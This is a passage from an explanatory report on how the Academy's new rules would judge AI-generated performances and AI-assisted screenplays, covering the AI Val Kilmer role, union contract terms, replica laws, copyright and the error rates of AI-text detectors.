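| AI dubbing | The original performance and a voice to copy | The copied voice in another language, sometimes with altered lips | The original sound and a recording of whoever spoke the new lines |

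Performance capture satisfies the human-performance test if the finished character does what the actor did, though the match is never exact. Netflix Tudum's *Does Dance Monsters Use CGI?*, about a television contest in which dancers appear as digital creatures, describes editors correcting how a creature's feet met the floor and smoothing its movements. Corrections like these leave the performance recognisable. But if software gives the character a grief-stricken face when the actor's face was blank, the software has supplied some of the acting.

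A performance-capture role can also combine the work of several people. In *Better Man*, the actor Jonno Davies played the singer Robbie Williams as a computer-generated ape. Respeecher trained a voice model on Williams's recordings and asked him for extra recordings of laughing, crying and screaming. Everyone who contributed to the role was human, but a committee might have to decide whether enough of the performance was Davies's own for him to be the nominee.

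De-aging is usually a much easier case because the actor plays the whole scene. Al Pacino and Joe Pesci received nominations for *The Irishman* (2019), in which effects artists made them look decades younger. Respeecher says it can make a voice sound younger too. The main doubt is about newer software that learns a young face from an actor's old films, because it could replace the expression the actor made on set with one from those films. A committee would therefore want to compare the eyes and mouth in the take before and after de-aging.

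With face replacement, the actor may contribute much less than the audience thinks. Productions commonly use it for stunts, filming a double and adding the star's face. For *Black Swan* (2010), effects artists put Natalie Portman's face on a professional dancer, Sarah Lane, in some of the ballet shots, and Portman won Best Actress. Both women are human, so the new condition would not have supported a complaint that Lane deserved more of the credit.

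In AI dubbing, eligibility should depend on who delivered the new lines. If a voice actor records a Spanish lead's dialogue in English and software makes the recording sound like the lead, another actor has dubbed all the dialogue. The lead should therefore be ineligible, even though the audience hears a familiar voice. If the software instead generates the English speech from a written translation, no other actor is involved and the dubbing clause doesn't apply as written. The committee would then have to rely on the human-performance test, and it would be strange if the lead became eligible because a machine had replaced the voice actor.

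The question of AI dubbing will not arise for most foreign-language films. The Academy judges the version shown in the qualifying run, where distributors can show the film in its original language with subtitles. Releasing an AI-dubbed version elsewhere would not change which version the Academy judged.

### A role part acted and part generated

Suppose an actress has the lead in a thriller, and her character is on screen for 60 minutes. She films 36 of them and then breaks her leg. With her agreement, the studio generates the other 24 minutes using a digital replica. She records the dialogue for 10 of those minutes from home, and software produces both the face and the voice for the remaining 14.

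She performed on camera for 60% of the role. If the minutes with only her voice also count, she performed 46 of the 60 minutes, or about 77%. The published rule contains no percentage, so neither figure determines whether the role is eligible.

If the rule requires humans to have performed all of the role, the 14 minutes disqualify her. But a two-second generated shot of her character running across a roof would disqualify her too. The Academy can hardly have intended that, since films have used digital doubles in dangerous scenes for decades. If some human performance is enough, an actor could film five minutes and have software generate the other 55, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The committee will have to draw a line somewhere in between, and producers don't know where it will be.

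A fixed percentage would help studios plan. The studio in this example could work out, before generating anything, whether to wait for the leg to heal. A fixed percentage would also make it harder for a committee to favor a famous actress over an unknown one. The Academy has used such thresholds before. Under the 98th Academy Awards rules, for example, animation of the main subjects had to appear in at least 75% of an animated feature's running time.

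If the Academy applied that 75% threshold to acting, the actress in the thriller would fail on her camera minutes but pass if her voice recordings counted. The method of counting also mattered in the dispute over *Black Swan* after Portman's Oscar. Lane said that Portman had done about 5% of the full-body dance shots. The director, Darren Aronofsky, replied that 111 of the film's 139 dance shots, or 80%, were Portman alone, and that her share by screen time was over 90%. These figures conflict less directly than they seem to, because Lane was counting only shots that showed the whole body.

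Some minutes also matter more than others. If the 14 generated minutes include the character's confession, the scene that voters are most likely to remember, then the 77% figure overstates the actress's contribution. A fixed threshold would also encourage producers to work around it. The studio could reach 75% on camera minutes by cutting 12 generated minutes of driving and walking, and still keep the generated confession. Counting minutes doesn't make sense for *The Brutalist*, where an actor and software both contributed to the same word.

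The objections to a percentage threshold are stronger when it decides eligibility than when it only triggers a review. The Academy could require producers to declare any acting entry with more than, say, five AI-generated minutes and leave the decision to the actors' committee. If the committee also published brief reasons for its decisions, producers would gradually learn what it accepts without having a number to aim for.

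## Establishing the performer's consent

The Academy's acting rule also requires that humans perform the role "with their consent". For most roles this adds nothing, since an actor who signs a contract and turns up on set has agreed to play the part. The condition matters when a production uses a performer's work or likeness beyond what the performer agreed to.

A studio could record an actor's movements for one film and reuse them, with a new face, for the villain of the sequel without the actor's consent to play that role. The role might pass the human-performance test because a human made every movement, so the lack of consent would be the Academy's best ground for refusing the entry.

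In the rule's wording, "their" refers to the humans who performed, so it ought to cover a body double or a voice actor as well as the star. The Academy hasn't said whether its committee would ask about anyone except the person up for the award, or when the consent must exist. Consent a producer gets after the release looks more like a settlement, so a committee should want a document that predates the use. Withdrawn consent is harder to deal with, because a double who could withdraw it in January could block the star's nomination.

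The rule also doesn't specify what the performer must consent to. An actor could reasonably agree to be filmed but refuse consent to a digital replica or to AI training. A digital replica lets the production show the actor doing things they never did. In training, a developer uses recordings to build an AI model, which may then generate people who resemble nobody in particular.

The Academy's phrase on consent clearly covers filming, and it should cover a replica that extends a role the actor partly played. It is hard to apply to training, because the thousands of people whose films were used to train a model to generate faces did not perform the role the model later helps create.

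### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

The director Coerte Voorhees cast Val Kilmer as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, in a drama about the archaeologists Ann and Earl Morris. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *AI-generated Val Kilmer to posthumously star in new movie* (2026), Voorhees said the part had attracted Kilmer five years earlier because Kilmer identified as part Native American. Kilmer was on a call sheet, but Nerdist's *AI Brings Back Val Kilmer* reported that he was too ill to reach the set. He had been treated for throat cancer for nearly a decade, and a tracheostomy had damaged his voice. He died of pneumonia in 2025 at 65.

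According to The Journal, the rest of the cast filmed their scenes several years ago, and the film then stalled in postproduction. In March 2026 the production company, First Line Films, announced that it would generate Kilmer's performance with AI. Sempere (2026) reported in *As deep as the grave* that the generated Kilmer was on screen for about an hour of a three-hour film, which Voorhees was still editing. The character appears at several ages, with a reconstructed voice.

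Sempere lists archive images, voice recordings and family material as the sources. Lang (2026), in *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film*, adds that Voorhees "studied" Kilmer's work in *Heat* and *Batman Forever*. That could mean the director watched the films closely or fed them to the software. The difference matters for permission because Kilmer's family can hand over home videos but does not own the copyright in those two films.

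The filmmakers told ABC News that Val Kilmer's estate approved the project, received payment and contributed material (*AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film*, 2026). Kilmer's daughter Mercedes was among those who gave permission, according to 2 News (2026). Voorhees and his brother John, the film's producer, told The Journal that they had followed the guidelines of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and were "a demonstrator for how to do it ethically and correctly". The union did not immediately respond to questions about it.

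The estate's permission to use Kilmer's face and voice does not make Father Fintan a role that a human performed. It bears only on consent, and even there it is an imperfect fit, since the rule refers to the consent of the people who performed. The only agreement that the filmmakers attribute to Kilmer himself was to play the part in person. His family told Voorhees that he "really wanted to be a part of this". There is no particular reason to doubt that, but it doesn't show that he wanted software to play his role. Kilmer worked with the company Sonantic on an AI copy of his voice in 2021, so he wasn't hostile to the technology, but he was alive to judge that result.

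The answer could change if a stand-in had acted the scenes and software had added Kilmer's face and voice. The stand-in would then have the better claim to a nomination, if credited in the legal billing.

The Academy won't have to rule on the role this season. First Line Films expects to release the film in 2027, so it would compete at the 100th Oscars, when the rules may be worded differently.

The footage has drawn criticism. When the filmmakers showed the trailer at the CinemaCon trade show in April, AP noted that the recreation had become a "hot button topic". They released seven minutes of footage in August and a three-minute scene in December. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, found that other viewers called that scene "soulless". Coerte Voorhees compared it to the arrival of *Avatar* or *Star Wars*. The A.V. Club called it "a hollow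 mimic of a beloved actor" in *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026).

### What the actors' contracts require

SAG-AFTRA won its first detailed terms on replicas in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. The *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of those terms, distinguishes two kinds of replica. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica with the participation of a performer hired for the film. An "independently created" replica depicts someone who was not hired for the film.

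For an employment-based replica, the producer needs the performer's consent to the scanning session, normally with 48 hours' notice, and again to any use of the replica in new material. The second consent must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The producer also pays for the days the performer would have worked in person. Use in another film requires a new agreement, which the producer generally cannot obtain when first hiring the performer, except for named projects such as the parts of a trilogy.

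A performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without consenting, the producer must ask the performer's authorised representative for consent, or the union if nobody can find a representative.

Those terms probably did not bind the Kilmer production. The clause on independently created replicas applies only to films that started principal photography after a date in early 2024, and the cast of *As Deep as the Grave* seems to have filmed before then. The brothers say they followed the union's terms anyway, and they may well have, but their statement is not evidence that the union approved the result.

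The union and the studios reached their next agreement on 2 May 2026, a day after the Academy announced its acting rule. Talks had begun on 9 February, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), an announcement by the studios' bargaining body, AMPTP. Members ratified the deal with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily, and it runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The table compares its main AI terms, as summarised in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), with those of the 2023 agreement.

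| Use | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from the film's own footage, without a scan | Definition required the performer's participation | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
| Altering a recorded scene | No consent if it stays substantially "as scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Only a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
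| Independently created replica | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the day performer rate, and residuals (repeat payments) where an actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub a film into another language | No consent | Consent, for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | Must bring "significant additional value", with a strict bargaining schedule |
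| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular talks about payment, "if any" | Written notice to the union and talks on request, for certain paid licences |

Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. If they transfer a replica to another company, they remain responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the company's finances and the company accepts the same duties in writing.

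The clause on synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood is the loosest of these because the contract does not define "significant additional value", according to insiders quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a human actor and a digital replica, which is a stricter test than comparison with an actor alone. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said this undercuts the usual excuse that a scene is too dangerous for a human, because a replica of a paid and consenting actor could do it.

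For that comparison, the agreement counts "digital replication" as human performance, which is nearly the opposite of the Academy's position. A fully generated Kilmer qualifies under the agreement because a real actor's estate is paid and can refuse. The same role is ineligible for an acting award because no human performed it. Both rules make sense, since the union is protecting jobs and control over likenesses while the Academy is judging acting. But compliance with the union's terms is a poor guide to Oscar eligibility.

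The studios rejected a simpler rule, known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax", that would have required a production using a synthetic performer to pay the union what a member would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. That is a reasonable objection to a set payment but a weaker one to a general principle, and the studios did accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". After ratification, their bargaining body praised what the industry can achieve when it "works toward practical solutions" (AP, 2026).

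### Proof of consent and films outside the contracts

For an Oscar entrant, the most useful part of these contracts is the paperwork. A performer who agrees to a replica must sign or initial that clause separately, or sign a separate document. A committee can then compare the description of the intended use with the finished film. If an actress signed for a replica in two driving scenes and the film also contains a generated confession, the document shows that she did not consent to the confession.

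A missing consent form proves much less than a signed one, because many alterations need no consent under the 2023 terms. These include changes to pitch, tone, clarity, timing and continuity, and the use of digital technology for activities too dangerous for a human. A production that corrected an accent might therefore have no signed form and have done nothing wrong.

Most films at the 99th Oscars started shooting before the new agreement took effect in July 2026, so their paperwork will usually follow the older terms. Other films fall outside both contracts. A small independent producer may never have signed with the union, and a foreign film normally hires its actors under local agreements or none. In the UK, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid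 to avoid strikes* (2026). But the vote was only indicative, and Equity was still pressing for an enforceable standard.

Under the 2023 terms, a union film may use an independently created replica without the performer's consent if the US Constitution's free-speech protections cover the use, as they may in satire, docudrama or biography. The Academy has made no such exception.

Under the 2023 replica terms, a breach goes to arbitration, where the arbitrator can award only money and cannot stop the release. The arbitrator also might not decide the case until after the ceremony.

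### California, New York and Congress

State law protects some performers whom union contracts don't cover. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 2602 has made a replica clause in a performer's contract unenforceable if all three of these conditions are met: the clause lets a replica do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union contract that covers them. A very similar New York law took effect the same month. A vague clause can still be enforceable if the performer had a lawyer negotiating those rights.

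Separate laws protect performers after death. Under California's Assembly Bill 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a dead personality in a film without the rights holders' permission owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, with exceptions that include satire and some biographical portrayals. Since 2021, New York has protected performers for 40 years after death if they lived in the state when they died. Its original law let a filmmaker avoid liability for a replica by adding a conspicuous disclaimer. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that strengthened the requirement to get permission from heirs or executors.

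Members of both parties in Congress reintroduced a federal bill, NO FAKES, in April 2025. It would give everyone a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A living adult could license that right for at most ten years at a time, and it would last up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept renewing it. The Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade body, backed the bill after pressing for exemptions that would let filmmakers portray real people. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

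These laws determine who may use a person's likeness. A producer could comply with all of them, as the Kilmer filmmakers may have done, and still have no performance to submit for an Oscar.

### How consent can fail

Broad clauses are probably the most common problem. Both the union contracts and the state laws rely on a "reasonably specific" description, and people can disagree about what that means. If the actress who broke her leg partway through filming the thriller agreed after the accident to a list of generated scenes, that agreement is good evidence of consent. But if the studio relied on a line in her original contract allowing a replica "as the production requires", she had no idea what she was agreeing to when she signed. A committee that took the consent condition seriously would give that line very little weight.

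Background actors have less power to refuse. Under the 2023 terms, a producer can ask for a scan when booking an actor, and the actor can consent by initialling the day's voucher. Someone who needs the day's pay and expects the same casting office to call again may feel unable to say no. The 2026 agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for a scan, but they don't have to give it unless asked.

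The studios have long denied that they want to scan extras once and use the scans forever. In July 2023 their bargaining body said that its proposal limited the use of a replica to the film that had hired the actor, and required consent and payment for any other use. The final contract includes that limit and also bars producers from using a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that actor. It does not remove the pressure on extras to agree to a scan on the day of filming. The Academy's rule won't help either, because uncredited extras aren't entered for acting awards.

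When a performer has died, the heirs may disagree, and one relative's signature may not be enough. The 2023 contract requires consent from whoever holds the rights under "applicable law", which depends on the state and on any will. In California, if the performer left no instructions, heirs who together hold more than half of the rights can exercise them for everyone. A widow and one of two children could approve a replica over the other child's objection. If there is no widow, each child holds half and neither can approve it alone.

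Consent to training poses a different problem, because there may be nobody to ask. The 2023 contract requires a producer to get a performer's consent if the producer types that performer's name and a facial feature into an AI system and the resulting synthetic performer recognisably has that feature. A producer who asks only for "a tired detective in his fifties" might get a face that draws on hundreds of actors, none of whom can show that the face is theirs.

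The 2026 agreement does not give those actors a veto. A producer has to notify the union only when an unaffiliated company pays for a licence to train a commercially available, public-facing system. A studio that trains a model for its own use does not have to give notice under that clause. Even when the clause applies, the notice goes to the union, so individual actors may never learn that a studio has licensed their performances.

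## Deciding whether a human wrote the screenplay

The writing rule requires a screenplay to be human-authored and to have an explicit screenwriting credit in the film's legal billing. Only the human-authorship requirement is new, and much of the news coverage mentioned only that one. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences already required the credit in Rule Twenty-four for the 98th Oscars. Two other conditions in that rule drew less attention. The entrant must submit the final shooting script as a PDF, and "production companies or entities of any kind" cannot compete as writers.

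The ban on entities would probably have excluded a chatbot with a writing credit even before 2026. It could also exclude human work. According to Inquisitr, the nine composers of *Behemoth!* took a joint credit as "The Behemoth! Collective". If nine screenwriters did the same, the committee might treat their collective as an entity.

According to *And the Oscar Does Not Go to… AI ‘Actors’ and AI-Written Screenplays*, "AI-edited" screenplays are ineligible as well as AI-written ones. Neither the Academy's announcement nor the writing rule mentions editing. Taken literally, a ban on AI editing would exclude a writer who accepted a single correction from a grammar checker. It would also be hard to reconcile with Rule Two's neutrality towards AI tools. The article is partly right, though, because a chatbot asked to "edit" a scene may replace most of the dialogue. The committee would then have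 to ask who wrote the result, whatever the writer called the request.

The word "demonstrably" appears only in the acting rule, although The Next Web wrote that the credited writer must have "demonstrably authored the work". A screenwriter who cannot prove authorship therefore has a better argument than an actor who cannot prove a performance. The screenplay rule also doesn't require the author to be a particular human, so a screenplay is still human-authored if an uncredited script doctor rewrote the last act.

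The writers' committee doesn't routinely check authorship. Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, it reviews the legal billing of every eligible film, and the branch then votes. The final shooting script doesn't show where its words came from. The committee will probably consider authorship only if somebody raises a doubt and the Academy uses its right to request information.

### How much help a writer can accept

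"Human-authored" has at least two reasonable meanings. It could mean that a person wrote the words, or that a person made the creative decisions, even if software produced some of the sentences. Both meanings lead to the same decision for most scripts, but not for some of the most likely uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Did a person write the words? | Did a person make the creative decisions? | Position under the rule |
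|---|---|---|---|
| Research, spelling, formatting | Yes | Yes | Clearly allowed |
| Comments on a draft that the writer then revises | Yes | Yes | Clearly allowed |
| An AI outline, with every scene by the writer | Yes | Partly | Open, probably allowed |
| Machine translation of a finished human script | No | Mostly | Open |
| AI rewrites of scenes the writer drafted | Partly | Mostly | Open |
| AI drafts of most scenes from the writer's outline | Mostly no | Partly | Open, probably barred |
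| A full AI draft that the writer polishes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Probably barred |
| A full AI draft that nobody rewrites | No | No | Clearly barred |

The Next Web compared permissible AI help to "research, outlines, or conversations with collaborators". The comparison works for research but is harder to justify for outlines, because Hollywood treats inventing a story as writing and gives it a separate credit. Ronnie del Carmen, for example, was among the Oscar nominees for the original screenplay of *Inside Out* because he had a story credit. If a chatbot invents the plot of an original screenplay, it has done part of the work that the award honours.

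The objection is weaker for adapted screenplays, since the writer of an adaptation normally starts from someone else's plot. The rule requires a human-authored screenplay and doesn't mention the source. A writer could therefore take an AI-generated short story, write every line of a script from it, and have a reasonable claim to eligibility. A producer might also relabel an AI-generated first draft as "source material", but a committee should be able to detect this if the supposed adaptation keeps the draft's scenes and dialogue.

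Translation most clearly separates the two meanings of "human-authored", inventing the story and writing the words. Suppose a screenwriter in Seoul writes a thriller in Korean, and a chatbot translates it for an English-language production. She invented the characters, the structure and the jokes, but she wrote none of the English words the actors speak. It would seem harsh to deny that her script is human-authored. Yet the same reasoning would also count a script as human-authored if the writer gave a chatbot three pages of detailed instructions for each scene and kept whatever came back, which many members of the writers' branch would presumably not call writing.

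Rewriting with AI is the least settled use and probably the most common. A writer may draft a scene, ask AI for ten versions of one speech, take a line from the fourth and rewrite the rest. After 60 such scenes, even the writer may not know how much of the script came from software. The Academy could leave these cases to its committee for a year or two, but the committee would still need some idea of what authorship is. The screenwriters' union and US copyright law have both had to develop one.

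### The Writers Guild contract

The Writers Guild of America negotiated its AI terms mainly to protect pay. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that before the 2023 agreement, writers feared studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, for a much lower fee. Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the Guild's bargaining committee, thought companies might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next negotiation in 2026.

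The contract that followed ran from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026, according to an annotated copy in the Los Angeles Times (2023). It excludes AI output from "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a company gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, the text doesn't count as assigned material when the company calculates pay, or as source material when the Guild determines credit. The company can't pay a rewrite fee, because the contract treats the person it hires as the first writer.

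A company must tell a writer when material it gives them contains AI-generated text. A writer may use AI if the company consents and the writer follows its policies.

Writers Guild members ratified a new agreement in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It took effect on 2 May, the day after the Academy announced its rule, and runs until 1 May 2030. According to the WGA summary, it preserves all the 2023 protections. The text of the agreement adds only one AI provision, a duty to notify the Guild of certain licences to train AI on scripts, much like the one in the actors' 2026 agreement. That duty may matter a great deal for writers' incomes, but it doesn't change how the contract treats authorship.

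Under the contract, AI text has no author, so a person who changes it can receive credit for all of it. This makes the contract an awkward definition of authorship for an award. When writers dispute a credit, Guild members read the successive drafts and decide who receives it. On an original screenplay, a later writer generally has to contribute at least half of the final script to share the screenplay credit. Someone who revises a fifth of a human colleague's script will therefore usually get no credit, but could get a sole "Written by" credit for making the same revisions to a chatbot's draft.

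This is sensible labour policy, because a company that gains nothing by generating the first draft has less reason to generate one. The 2026 agreement sets a new minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite" of a high-budget feature, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay, and a company couldn't use that cheaper category for an AI draft either. But the credit in the legal billing, which the Academy requires, may therefore hide whether a human wrote the screenplay.

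The contract also covers only Guild projects, which excludes many independent and foreign films and much American animation. Even on a Guild film, a writer may have finished the script before any company was involved, so there may have been nobody to ask for consent and no record of a request.

### Copyright law

US copyright law is closer to the Academy's question, because protection depends on where the expression in a work came from. The US Copyright Office set out its position in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. A writer doesn't lose copyright by using AI as an aid. A person owns the copyright in any of their own expression that remains perceptible in the finished work, and can also own it in a creative selection or arrangement of AI material and in creative changes to that material. Copyright doesn't protect material that the software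 generated without sufficient human control over the expression.

According to the Copyright Office, a screenwriter who asks a chatbot for ideas or an outline, and refers to the output without incorporating it, keeps full copyright in the resulting text. Prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output. The Office reasoned that prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that users of current systems control too little of the expression. It added that this could change if users gained more control.

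The courts have so far settled only the case in which no human is named as an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and listed his AI system as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human. It relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that base the length of copyright on an author's lifespan and give rights to an author's heirs, since a machine has neither. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. The appeals court didn't decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. Jason Allen's lawsuit, filed in Colorado in 2024, comes closer to that question. He sued after the Copyright Office refused to register a prize-winning image that he said had taken him at least 624 prompts.

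In 2024 the US Copyright Office registered a novel that Elisa Shupe had made with ChatGPT, but the copyright covered only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text. Copying the whole book would infringe that copyright, but anyone could use the individual generated sentences. A screenwriter who arranged generated scenes might get the same protection, but it would be a stretch to say that this person had authored the screenplay.

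When a studio employs or properly commissions a screenwriter, the script is usually a "work made for hire", and copyright law treats the studio as its author, provided that humans wrote it. The Academy, however, excludes companies from its writing awards.

Copyright law is useful to the Academy mainly as a model for assessing authorship. The Copyright Office identifies which parts of a work a person wrote and protects only those, rather than labeling the whole work "human" or "AI". The writers' committee could start the same way, but it would then have to decide whether the whole screenplay qualifies, which copyright law avoids, because the committee can't declare 60% of a screenplay eligible.

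### Scripts that pass one test and fail another

Suppose a studio generates a 110-page heist script and hires a Guild writer, who rewrites 20 pages and barely changes the other 90. The Guild contract treats the writer as the first writer, so the legal billing can properly read "Written by". Copyright protects the writer's 20 pages and perhaps the arrangement of the whole. On any natural reading of "human-authored", a script that is more than 80% generated should fail the Academy's condition. The first row of the table shows this script, and the other rows show other ways the tests can give different results.

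| Script | Guild contract | Copyright | Academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, 20 of 110 pages rewritten | Writer treated as first writer | Human pages and perhaps the arrangement | Probably ineligible |
| Human script, with chatbot research that the company didn't approve | Breach of contract | Full protection | Eligible |
| Human script credited only to a production company | Likely credit dispute | Full protection | Ineligible |
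| Korean script translated by a chatbot | Korean text is literary material, the AI translation isn't | Human expression that survives translation | Open |

A Guild credit or a copyright registration doesn't prove that a screenplay is eligible for an Oscar, nor does a breach of the Guild's AI terms prove that it's ineligible. The writer in the second row may have a problem with the studio, but the screenplay is still human-written.

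### What detectors and readers can tell

The tests above assume that the committee knows how the writer worked. If it doesn't, someone will almost certainly suggest running the screenplay through an AI-text detector. These programs score a passage by how closely it resembles language model output. The detectors of 2023 were unreliable, but the best ones have improved a great deal since then.

In a 2025 paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one. They took 1,992 human passages from six kinds of writing, including news articles, reviews and novels, and had four AI models write counterparts. The commercial detectors beat the free one, which wrongly flagged so much human writing that it would be useless to the Academy. The best detector, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on both human and generated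 text, and kept most of that accuracy on short passages and on text that another program had altered to evade detection.

Those results are impressive for text that is wholly human or wholly AI-generated, but mixed text is harder to classify. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested about a dozen detectors on more than 11,000 samples, using human writing that AI models had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged writing that AI had barely changed, and were poor at telling light polishing from heavy rewriting. That distinction matters most to a committee, because the rule probably allows light polishing and may bar heavy rewriting.

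Newer software is designed to measure how much AI has edited a text. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai and colleagues reported that their model sorted text into human, AI and mixed with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 90.4%. The team had ties to Pangram and so a commercial interest in the result, but the approach improves on a yes-or-no verdict. If the software labeled a script as mixed, the committee would still have to decide whether the script was human-authored.

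A determined writer may also be able to avoid detection. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared excerpts by trained writers with AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors. Detectors flagged 97% of the imitations produced by ordinary prompting, but only 3% of those produced after training a model on an author's complete works. The median cost of the second method was $81 per author, which a film with an awards campaign could easily afford.

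That study also bears on whether members of the writers' branch could tell whether a human wrote a script by reading it. Its 28 expert readers, who had graduate training in creative writing, strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from a prompted model, but their preference reversed once the model had trained on the author's books. Preferring a text is different from detecting who wrote it, but the reversal suggests that a script's quality would be poor evidence that a human wrote it.

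In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated, to people with different levels of chatbot experience. Five people who frequently used ChatGPT for writing, voting together, misjudged only one article, even though some of the generated ones had been reworded to hide their origin. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. If the finding carries over to scripts, the Academy should want committee members who use AI for writing, though its writers may trust those members least on this subject.

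None of these studies tested screenplays, so it is uncertain whether the finding carries over to them. A feature script gives a detector plenty of text, which should help. But much of that text is scene headings, short speeches and terse description, in a format that makes human writers sound alike. A shooting script may also contain lines from several writers, a director and an actor who improvised. Screenwriters also now have stronger models than the ones these researchers tested. Until someone measures error rates on real scripts, including partly rewritten ones, the committee would be guessing how far to trust a detector's score.

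### Why a good detector can still accuse the wrong writers

Even a known error rate is easy to misread. If AI wrote 10 of 200 eligible screenplays, a detector that catches 90% of AI scripts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 9 of the AI scripts and about 4 of the 190 human ones. Humans would have written roughly three in ten of the flagged scripts.

If the false alarm rate is 10%, the detector flags 19 human scripts along with the same 9 AI scripts. About two thirds of the accused writers did nothing wrong, even though the detector classified 90% of the scripts in each group correctly. False accusations outnumber correct ones because there are far more human scripts than AI scripts.

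| Assumed AI scripts among 200 | Assumed false alarm rate | AI scripts flagged | Human scripts flagged | Human share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | about 1 | about 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | about 4 | about 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 19 | about 68% |
| 2 | 2% | about 2 | about 4 | about 69% |

The last row assumes a fairly good detector and very little cheating. Most of the flagged scripts are again written by humans, and a low false alarm rate doesn't prevent this if AI scripts are rare. Nobody knows how many fully generated scripts reach the Oscars, but they are probably rare, because a film that reaches a qualifying run has usually employed many people who would notice.

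Checking a script scene by scene to find the generated parts makes a false flag more likely. If a script has 60 scenes and the detector has a 2% false alarm rate for each, a wholly human script has about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of getting through without a flag, so about 70% of human scripts would have at least one scene falsely flagged. This calculation assumes that errors in different scenes are independent, but a writer whose style confuses the detector once will probably confuse it again. Fewer human scripts would then be flagged, but some would have many false flags.

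The Academy could reasonably ask a writer for drafts after seeing an AI detector's result. It shouldn't treat that result as a finding against the writer, or a low score as proof that a human wrote the screenplay.

### What a committee could rely on

The committee has to rely on evidence of how the script was written. Like the Guild, it could read the drafts in order and check what each version added and who added it. If the film reached production, some of those drafts are hard to fake, because productions send the cast and crew late changes on dated revision pages, traditionally on coloured paper, and dozens of people may hold copies. But these pages only cover late changes, and doubts about AI will usually concern the first draft, which the writer may have produced alone.

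Testimony can fill some of the gap. The committee could ask the writer why a subplot disappeared between two drafts, or what the ending was before the director objected. People who have worked on a script for two years tend to give long, specific answers. But some good writers explain their work poorly, and someone who has spent months revising a generated draft will know it well too. Directors and producers can say what pages they received and when, but they usually didn't see the pages being written, and during an awards campaign they have a strong reason to support the writer. An assistant who saw more may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

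Contracts are more useful for detecting AI use than for ruling it out. The committee can decide where to look from a company's notice that it gave the writer AI-generated material, or from its consent to the writer's own use of AI, but neither document shows how much generated text remains in the final script. Many writers also sign a certificate of authorship promising the studio that the work is original, though an older template may not mention AI. If someone registered the script separately for copyright, the application should identify any substantial AI-generated text, and a knowingly false statement can bring a fine. A studio also has an incentive to be accurate because hiding generated material could put the registration at risk.

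This evidence favours studio screenwriters, who will have contracts, notes from executives and years of emailed drafts. A first-time writer who worked alone on one laptop and overwrote the same file every night may have only the finished text and an honest account of writing it. Since the writing rule doesn't require authorship to be demonstrable, the committee would have good grounds to accept that account unless it has specific evidence against it.

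## Judging AI use in animation, visual effects and other categories

The Academy's only AI rule for the work of editors, composers and effects artists is the AI paragraph in Rule Two. Under that paragraph, AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and voters consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". The Academy sets no condition for these artists like the one it sets for screenwriters.

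The rules for the animated feature award don't mention AI, but they define animation as human work. In November 2026, the Academy excluded a film whose images all came from generative AI.

### Applying Rule Two

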